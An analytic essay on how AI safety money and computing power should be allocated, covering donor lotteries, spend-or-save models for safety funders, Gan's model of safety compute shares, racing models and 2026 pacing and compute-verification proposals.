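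A donor lottery loses value when returns diminish steeply over the amount at stake. Shulman gives the example of a donor with $10,000 to give to an organisation with a $50,000 budget. Under logarithmic returns, giving the $10,000 directly is worth about 1.7 times as much as a 10 percent chance of giving $100,000. Shulman suggests that small donors use lotteries to reach between $50,000 and $500,000, because a donor with millions may already run short of excellent small opportunities.

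Giving What We Can ran 16 lotteries between 2018 and January 2025, with $4.7 million in winnings. It reports that 21 donors contributed about $109,000 towards a pot of $200,000 in the last one. It then stopped running lotteries to concentrate on pledges. These totals show that lotteries are practical, but they don't show whether the winners chose better than they would have with small sums.

### How other funders react

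A grant's true marginal return includes what other funders do because of it. Suppose they withdraw a share d of each dollar given. If a dollar achieves m in the project and v wherever the others move their money, the return is

(1 − d)·m + d·v

Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which a donor's gift leads others to move their money elsewhere, where it is worth 80 percent as much to the donor. If they withdraw 60 cents for each dollar the donor gives, the gift keeps 88 percent of its apparent value. If the money they moved were worth only 10 percent as much, the gift would keep 46 percent.

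A donor who trusts a larger funder can pay part of a grant the funder was about to make and ask it to contribute less. The funder then has more for its next-best project. The donor's money should therefore do at least as much good as the funder's last dollar, without the donor evaluating any projects.

A gift can also attract money from other funders. If $1 persuades them to add $2 that they would have spent on something half as useful, the gift achieves twice its direct effect. Cotton-Barratt had no data on how funders respond, but conjectures that they probably don't react in the very short term, may give more in the medium term if the work looks promising, and may eventually give less as the best opportunities disappear.

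If other funders will keep funding work on a problem until it is solved, extra money mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. If they are spending $1 billion a year, an additional $100 million would bring the solution about five weeks sooner and save them the last $100 million they would have spent. In AI safety, those five weeks might be worth a great deal if a dangerous system would arrive during them, but very little if it would arrive years later.

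Funders who don't tell each other their plans can give too much to the same project. Under logarithmic returns, A is the better choice until its total reaches $30 million. Two funders with $10 million each might both see this and give everything to A. Its total would then be $40 million, and the next dollar would be a third more valuable in B.

Expected future gifts matter for the same reason. If others were certain to give A another $200 million soon, a funder should judge A's next dollar as if A's total were $220 million instead of $20 million, and B's next dollar would be more than seven times as good. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy across all causes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that the estimate assumes the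 wealthy will give away around 10 percent of their wealth a year, while they have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent. Even uncertain gifts can change a funder's choice. In the example, B is the better choice if the chance that A will get the extra $200 million is above 37 percent.

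## Should safety money be spent now or saved?

If returns diminish within each year, a funder gets more research by spreading money over several years than by spending it all at once, and can invest the unspent money. But research lowers risk only if researchers finish it before the dangerous AI system arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

### A fund with an unknown deadline

Suppose a year's research is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power η, and unspent money grows at a yearly rate r. AGI has the same chance, h, of arriving in any year, and every unit of research done before then is equally useful. The fund gets the most useful research if it spends this share of its remaining money each year:

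(h − η·r) / (1 − η)

A dollar saved for a year grows to 1 + r dollars, but there is a chance h that it comes too late. The yearly budget should therefore rise over time if r is larger than h, and fall if h is larger. The table uses an exponent of 0.3, Cook's guess for safety research.

| Chance that AGI arrives each year | Median wait | Share to spend if money grows 8.5% a year | Share to spend if money grows 20% a year |
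|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 4% | none (keep saving) |
| 10% | 7 years | 11% | 6% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 25% | 20% |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 39% | 34% |

If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year and the fund grows 8.5 percent a year, an exponent of 0.6 would raise the share of the fund to spend each year from 25 to 37 percent. With a higher exponent, large yearly budgets lose less to duplication and higher pay, so the fund has less reason to spread out its spending.

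Research that builds on itself favours earlier spending. If the people trained with today's money go on to train others, the results could grow faster than any investment, and saving would be a mistake even without a deadline. Slow training is another reason to spend early. If a researcher takes three years to train and AGI arrives in five, money for training is useful only in the first two. The online essay *we need unhobbled donors* makes this argument for giving before the expected wave of new donations, and adds that organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies.

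### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer built the fullest model of this choice for AI safety philanthropy. A single funder controls all the money, M, and decides how much to spend each year on research, x_R, and on influence over AI development, x_I. With Cook's values, and money counted in millions of dollars, the stocks of money, research (R) and influence (I) change as follows:

- dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I
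- dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R
- dI/dt = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

In Cook's model, money grows by 20 percent a year at first, and this rate later falls to 8.5 percent. Research loses about 3 percent of its value a year, and influence loses about 25 percent. Existing influence makes further influence cheaper, but competition makes it more expensive. To reflect this competition, c falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02. The full model also lets existing research change the cost of new research, but Cook set that effect to zero.

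The exponent of 0.3 for research is only a quick guess. Across Cook's 90 percent range of 0.1 to 0.6, doubling a year's spending produces between 7 and 52 percent more research. Most of the elasticities from science funding are above 0.3.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, P. Each can partly replace the other, but having much more of one than of the other is inefficient. The chance of success if AGI arrives is

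1 / (1 + e^(−l·(P − P₀)))

where l sets the steepness of the S-shaped curve and P₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance. The published technical description leaves out the reciprocal, which would make the "probability" greater than 1 and make it fall as preparedness rises. This is evidently a misprint, since the article's simplified version has the correct formula. The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2 percent a year for other catastrophes.

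The next table gives the recommended spending for 2022 to 2030 as a yearly share of the funder's money. The second column follows from the model's settings for each difficulty. Spending $100 million a year adds about 4 units of research a year before losses, and spending $1 billion a year adds about 8.

| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had come in 2022) | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
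|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 64 units | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Shorter timelines raise the spending rate at every level of difficulty. Greater difficulty raises it if AGI is close but lowers it if AGI is far away, probably because a funder far from the steep part of the curve can save to reach it only if there is time. In each case, the funder spends roughly equal amounts on research and influence.

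Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year in 2022. The recommended schedules score 39 percent higher in the model than spending 4 percent a year indefinitely in the medium case with a 2030 median, but less than 2 percent higher in the hard case with a 2050 median. Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random and found that the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, though this used few samples.

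A funder doesn't need a very precise forecast to use the model. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) compared forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast could raise the score by about 20 to 40 percent by switching to the right schedule. Changing the funder's confidence in either forecast by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference.

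### Rich and poor funders on an S-shaped curve

How fast a funder should spend depends on how much money it starts with. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and any money saved past the early date doubles. Suppose also that the chance of success is an S-shaped function of total spending, with a midpoint at $100 million and a steepness of 0.1 per $1 million.

A funder with $50 million should save it. Spending everything now gives it a 0.7 percent chance of success, whenever AGI arrives. If it saves everything, it will almost certainly fail if AGI comes early, but if AGI comes late it will have $100 million and a 50 percent chance, so its overall chance is 25 percent. A funder with $150 million should spend now, because that gives it a 99 percent chance whenever AGI arrives, while saving would give it only a 50 percent chance overall.

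The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model behaves in the same way. With the assumed $4 billion, it scores 0.317. With $40 billion, it goes straight to the steep part of the curve and scores 0.668. With $400 million, it saves to reach the steep part later and scores 0.092. Even with $4 million, it scores 0.031, because the field already has some research and influence. Around the starting point, 10 percent more money raises the score by about 5 percent, an elasticity of roughly 0.5.

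The curve depends on everyone's spending, so a small donor isn't a poor funder in this sense. If other funders have already brought the field to the steep part, a $10,000 gift does the most good if given now. If saving could never bring the field to the steep part, Cook and Corlouer recommend spending at a steadier rate.

### The unit of money and other problems

The model can include a "fire alarm", a period when funders know AGI is about to arrive and can spend some of their remaining money. The score rises by 36 percent if they can spend 10 percent of it over six months, and by 56 percent if they can spend 20 percent over a year. Cook expected rushed spending to buy little research, so the research exponent drops from 0.3 to 0.05 during this period.

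Trammell pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, then depends on the unit of money. Suppose the funder spends $500 million. In millions, that amount is 500, and lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts the research it buys by 79 percent. In billions, it is 0.5, and the same change increases the research by 19 percent.

Cook replied that the main results include no spending after an alarm. The model also measures money in millions of dollars and starts with thousands of these units, so a lower exponent does reduce research, as intended. This answers only part of the criticism, because the size of the reduction still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, and would be 96 percent if money were measured in thousands of dollars. Cook proposed keeping the same exponent and multiplying the output by a constant instead. Cook later called the original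 method "subtly problematic" but had not recomputed the results. The estimated gains from a fire alarm are therefore unreliable, but the rates in the table above don't depend on them.

Trammell also doubted that the best spending schedule for a single funder suits someone who controls only part of the money, since that person has to consider how other funders and AI developers will respond. Cook thought that treating funders as one was a good enough approximation because AI safety funders share a goal. That assumption was more plausible in 2022 than it is now that thousands of Anthropic employees could become donors.

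Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research by outsiders, such as AI companies and universities. If these outsiders would do most of the necessary work anyway, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters.

### Dickens and Ord on waiting

Dickens reached much lower spending rates with a different model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In this model, humanity survives AGI if total research spending has passed an unknown threshold, and donors decide once a decade how much to spend. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, spending peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. Donors spend 5 percent a year in the first decade if the median is ten years away, and nothing for the first 50 years if it is a century away.

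Dickens's spending rates are low mainly because the model gives value to money left over after AGI. In an earlier version that gave this money no value, spending was far higher each decade, and sometimes everything was spent. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value. That assumption suits a fund that exists only for AI safety, while Dickens's current one suits a donor with other uses for the money.

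The value Dickens gives to leftover money also depends on the unit used to count it. The model values survival at the logarithm of the remaining capital and extinction at zero. If donors have $4 billion, spending half of it lowers the value of survival by 8 percent when capital is counted in millions of dollars, but by 50 percent when it is counted in billions. The result that donors should spend faster when AGI is closer is more trustworthy than the model's exact percentages.

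In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered researchers' time instead of money. He argued that people see distant risks poorly, so early research may address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought research on a specific problem could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value if done early rather than later, while work that helps a field grow or choose a better direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. Research that takes many successive steps also has to start early, but Ord was least certain how much this mattered.

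Ord relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Twelve years have passed, and researchers can now test their methods on AI systems that do much of what people once could only imagine AI doing. This makes the case much weaker both for delaying specific research and for recruiting people who will need a decade to become useful.

### Saving for AI workers

The strongest current argument for saving is that AI workers may soon do research that people do now. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold by then, and that funders could hire AI workers without the usual delays. MacAskill mainly worries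 that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which AI labour can't speed up. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) is a reply written for Manifund, which would like more money now for its own grants. According to the reply, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give 5 percent of its budget by the end of 2029, while Manifund favours 30 to 50 percent. Other future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding, but if everyone's money grows tenfold first, the same donor might be adding $10 billion to existing funding of $1 trillion a year.

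If returns are logarithmic, the gift in that example does about 70 times as much good now as later. Cheaper research alone wouldn't change this, because a one percent increase in funding would add the same benefit even if every dollar bought ten times as much research. Saving could still be better if AI workers made returns diminish much more slowly, for instance by removing the shortage of researchers.

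Part of the disagreement is about goals. Carol N notes that MacAskill puts more weight on how good the future is if humanity survives than on preventing extinction. Ways to improve that future may be clearer during an intelligence explosion, but research on how to survive the explosion has to come before it.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer based their estimate of $4 billion for AI safety on about $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community. Of that wealth, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed the month after they published. Without his fortune, the same method would have given about $2.3 billion, which would have made the funder look poor.

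The funder now looks rich. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) values Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts at about $144 billion in shares. This excludes the founders' pledges, which are worth $112 billion at the offer price but aren't legally binding. None of the money is reserved for AI safety. If AI safety received 15 percent of the $144 billion, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed in 2022, it would get about $22 billion. Spending 5 to 35 percent of that each year would come to between $1.1 billion and $7.6 billion, compared with the roughly $1.8 billion the largest funders expect to give in 2026.

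Cook and Corlouer's main forecast, a median of 2040 from the forecasting site Metaculus, now looks late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Even the 2030 median, which was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer published, is now about four years away. If money grows by 8.5 percent a year, the simple rule at the start of this section gives 9 percent a year for an eight-year median and 21 percent for a four-year one.

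Both changes support Cook and Corlouer's conclusion that spending 3 percent a year is too little. The exact rates are out of date, and the equal split between research and influence was sensitive to the model's assumptions. When Cook let research fully replace influence, nearly all the money went to research. Forethought also warns that if AGI comes very soon, funders may be unable to spend tens of billions of dollars well.

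Much of the new money can't be spent yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. A funder with cash today can therefore pay for research before the field gets more crowded. If total spending rose 3.6-fold again next year and the exponent were 0.3, a dollar saved until then would have to grow to about $2.45 to buy as much extra research as a dollar spent now.

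## How should an AI company divide its computing power?

Unlike a fund, which can save money for later, an AI company can't save unused computing time. It can use its chips to serve customers, to develop stronger models (capability research) or to make models safer. Even small changes in this division involve large sums. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures Gan takes from the company's registration statement. At that rate, one percent of this spending is about $220 million a year, compared with the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025.

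### Pledges and disclosures

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, it dissolved the team responsible for this work. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Even a company that kept such a pledge might soon be devoting only a small share of its computing power to safety, because the pledge covers a fixed amount. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 20 percent of the original amount is 1.25 percent of the total two years later.

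In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed how it uses its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing power between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of the year. If the other 73 percent all went to research, safety's share of the total would be about 4.4 percent.

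The 6 percent figure covers a single week and relies on employees' best-effort labels. Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company could therefore have a large safety staff and still give safety a low share of its computing power. Judging whether that share is too low requires knowing what the next percentage point would achieve.

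### How learning responds to computing power

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is the most detailed attempt to answer that question. In the model, safety knowledge grows in proportion to

½ + ½·√(s/s₀)

where s is the share of computing power in safety research and s₀ is its starting value of 5 percent. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use. The last column of the table gives the time in which research halves all later hazard, at the speed of learning Gan uses.

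| Safety share | Speed of learning | Time to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 16 months |
| 5% | 1 | 8 months |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 months |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 months |
| 45% | 2 | 4 months |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 months |

Doubling the speed of learning takes nine times the starting share of computing power. At the starting share, a 1% increase in safety computing power speeds up learning by about 0.25%. This elasticity of 0.25 is near the bottom of the range economists have found for science funding. It rises towards 0.5 as the share grows, because the part of learning that needs no computing power becomes a smaller fraction of the total.

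### A speed of learning fitted to a judgment

Gan took the speed of learning from an example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The example covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example".

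Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research keeps its 5 percent share. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and 40 percent to 0.51, so a year of research has to remove nearly two-thirds of the hazard, which means halving it about every eight months.

Gan attributes all of the fall to 40 percent to a year of learning, which probably makes safety research look too productive. AI Futures Project expects its risk caps to encourage companies to choose safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw those that misbehave, and part of the fall would come from these measures.

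The judgment is also no evidence of how much a larger safety share would help, because the share stays at 5 percent throughout the pause. The square root is Gan's own assumption, and so is the claim that half of learning needs no computing power.

### Who should give up computing power?

At full speed, Gan's company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. A regulator wants to minimise the risk within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

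If the extra computing power comes from the customers' share, the safety share can rise to 14.8 percent, leaving 35.2 percent for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 58 percent, and every new capability arrives on the same date as before.

Each percentage point of computing power taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each level of capability arrives, but it also keeps existing models in use for longer. Gan distinguishes state hazard, which builds up for every month that a model of a given ability is in use, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model, however quickly. A delay prolongs exposure to state hazard but doesn't change exposure to step hazard. Overall, a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from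 customers.

Whether the company should take computing power only from customers, or from capability research too, depends on whether customers can immediately use the chips that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period. If they can, finishing late hurts customers a lot, so taking computing power only from them in the first place does less harm. If they can't, capability research should give some up too. Only customers should give up computing power if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the company's total after the takeoff period.

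This threshold changes a lot when the inputs change. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the computing power, the company should move some of it to other uses, regardless of what customers could use later. Anthropic spent at least 73 percent on purposes other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that it should take the computing power for extra safety work from capability research. That conclusion is uncertain because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use. Estimates put OpenAI's research share above 64 percent in 2024, at about three-quarters, and below it in 2025, at about half.

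### Why safety work should come early

The regulator can lower the risk further, with no added loss to customers, by changing the safety share over time. In Gan's best schedule, the company starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and cuts this to 5 percent by the halfway point to the final level of capability. This lowers the risk from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent, while a constant share lowers it to 58 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the schedule lowers it to 14 percent and a constant share to 16 percent.

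Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that follows, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less when computing power goes to safety research at the start, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models. The early period lasts for most of the 18 months, since capability rises slowly at first and reaches its halfway point after about 15 months.

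AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the takeoff period, when stronger AI systems could help with safety research. Gan assumes that such systems make capability research ten times as fast for the same computing power, but keeps the productivity of safety research constant. Safety research would have to become more than 3.2 times as productive before the company could have reason to increase its safety work over time relative to serving customers. Such a rise is plausible if AI agents can do most safety research, but under Gan's formula even that might not be enough.

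### Other assumptions about safety research

Gan also tested a fixed safety share of 14.5 percent, with the computing power taken from customers, under other assumptions. The danger that models would pose without any safety knowledge is the same in every row.

| Assumption | Risk with 5% in safety | Risk with 14.5% in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
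| Research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |
| Learning grows with the amount of computing power, not just its share | 59% | 35% |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75% | 59% |
| The danger continues after the takeoff period | almost 100% | 99% |

When research is a quarter as productive, nearly tripling the share of computing power spent on safety still removes about 12 percent of the cumulative hazard. But the hazard is so high that the chance of catastrophe falls by only about one percentage point. A company could therefore make progress in safety research while barely reducing the chance of catastrophe.

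The shape of the curve mainly affects where the computing power should come from. If learning grew with the safety share raised to the power 0.2 instead of with its square root, doubling the share would speed up learning by 7 percent. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated computing power, doubling the share would speed it up by 4 percent. Either result would make slowing capability research more attractive, because ordinary learning continues during the extra time. If all learning needed dedicated computing power, doubling the share would speed it up by 41 percent, which would strengthen the case for moving chips to safety without slowing the company down.

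Safety research can also advance capability, and this spillover can, unexpectedly, help reduce risk. Gan tests a case where computing power used for safety advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount used for capability research. If safety's share of computing power stays fixed at 14.5 percent, the spillover barely changes the risk. But a regulator who knew about it could lower the risk by another 5.4 percentage points, because faster progress would leave room to move more computing power into safety.

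Without spillovers, the best constant division of computing power hardly depends on how productive safety research is, because the regulator has already decided how much customers may lose. In all ten such cases, the same division comes within 0.15 points of the best available. As with a charity's fixed budget, the productivity of research affects the result much more than it affects the best division.

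### Competing companies

Gan's regulator controls a single company, but a company with competitors has a reason to neglect safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A company that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left for safety. If more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

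For example, suppose two companies each have a 50 percent chance of winning the race and, if they win, a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One moves computing power from safety to speed, which raises its chance of winning to 55 percent and its risk of catastrophe if it wins to 12 percent. Its chance of winning without a catastrophe rises from 45 to 48.4 percent. If the other company does the same, each again has a 50 percent chance of winning, but only a 44 percent chance of winning without a catastrophe. Both would have been better off if they had been required to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety.

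More computing power wouldn't necessarily solve this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of that cut-off the market is on.

Progress in safety research may not end a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the shared danger begins once the stronger company's capability exceeds a safety threshold. Equally capable companies can both pause if they are only slightly above the threshold. But the companies can also keep racing at full speed, because neither gains by slowing down alone. In one version of the model, this remains true even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the companies can advance.

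### What a month's delay buys

Researchers can learn more during a pause, but existing models can still cause a catastrophe in that time. Nick Bostrom weighs the safety gained by waiting against the danger of waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), as Damon Binder did in a 2021 essay. Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today. Delay also harms them in another way, because some will die before AI can improve medicine.

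Leaving that cost aside, an extra month's pause in Gan's model lowers the risk if

σ·A > h

where σ is the rate at which research reduces later hazard, A is the total hazard still to come and h is the monthly hazard from models already in use. The table applies this condition to Gan's baseline, assuming that the company gets no new chips during the pause.

| Start of the pause | Hazard still to come | Monthly hazard during the pause | The pause helps if research halves the hazard within |
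|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the takeoff period | 1.39 | 0.002 | 34 years |
| Halfway to the final capability | 1.04 | 0.053 | 14 months |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.66 | 0.183 | 2.5 months |

If 5 percent of computing power goes to safety research, the hazard halves in eight months, so a pause helps at the beginning and at the halfway point. A pause at the three-quarters point increases the risk even if all computing power goes to safety, because halving the hazard would still take 2.9 months.

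The late pause looks bad partly because Gan assumes that half of the hazard comes from models in use and that stronger models don't speed up safety research. If stronger models made ordinary safety research more than 3.2 times as fast, a pause at three-quarters of the way would help. It could also help if the company withdrew its most dangerous models during the pause. In one of Bostrom's models, a later pause can be worth more than an early one.

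The value of a longer pause depends just as much on learning. In Gan's baseline, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, but Gan chose the speed of learning to produce that result. If research were a quarter as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the same pause would lower it to 67 percent. With no learning, the risk would rise to 76 percent.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

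In 2026, AI researchers and company leaders made several proposals to "pace" AI development, which means delaying when AI reaches a given capability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that slower progress could give safety work an extra year or two.

AI Futures Project suggests that companies could have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, cutting capability research's share from 50 to 5 percent would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 to 33 months. The period less than doubles because the number of chips keeps growing and research speed depends on the square root of that number. Safety research would also run 1.6 times as fast, so the company would complete what amounts to 54 months of safety research at the original speed, rather than 18.

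That 15-month delay may be too long for one country acting alone. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, which is why Gan allows a delay of only 12 months. The delay would be shorter if some of the safety work also advanced capability. AI Futures Project assumes that this would have the same effect as putting another 5 percent of computing power into capability research, reducing the delay to about 10 months.

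Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up more durable rules.

Such limits work only if outsiders can check how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports that independent auditors verify. The auditors would need a definition of capability research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability research, which makes evasion harder but could discourage safety work that resembles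 capability research. AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the work they count as safety research, so that any capability gains would also help their competitors.

Growth in computing power reduces what a single company loses by pausing. If its computing power doubles every six months, a company that pauses for a year has four times as much afterwards. It can then make the same capability progress with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent, and use many of the rest for safety.

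In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines whether such a company could keep its monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling and still finish no more than 12 months late. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. This takes 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety, and the company has at most 30 months. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's baseline, no division of computing power can meet both limits.

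The same growth makes a pause between countries harder to maintain, because a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but less than six after two years. In this example, an agreement stays worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or about 25 if they also commit to verified safety research, which makes the agreement more valuable to both and secret development less tempting. These durations depend on assumptions about national interests and monitoring costs.

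Since nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces risk, a pause of fixed length could end too soon or last longer than necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits on capability and cross each one only when they have reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible measure of capability is pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.
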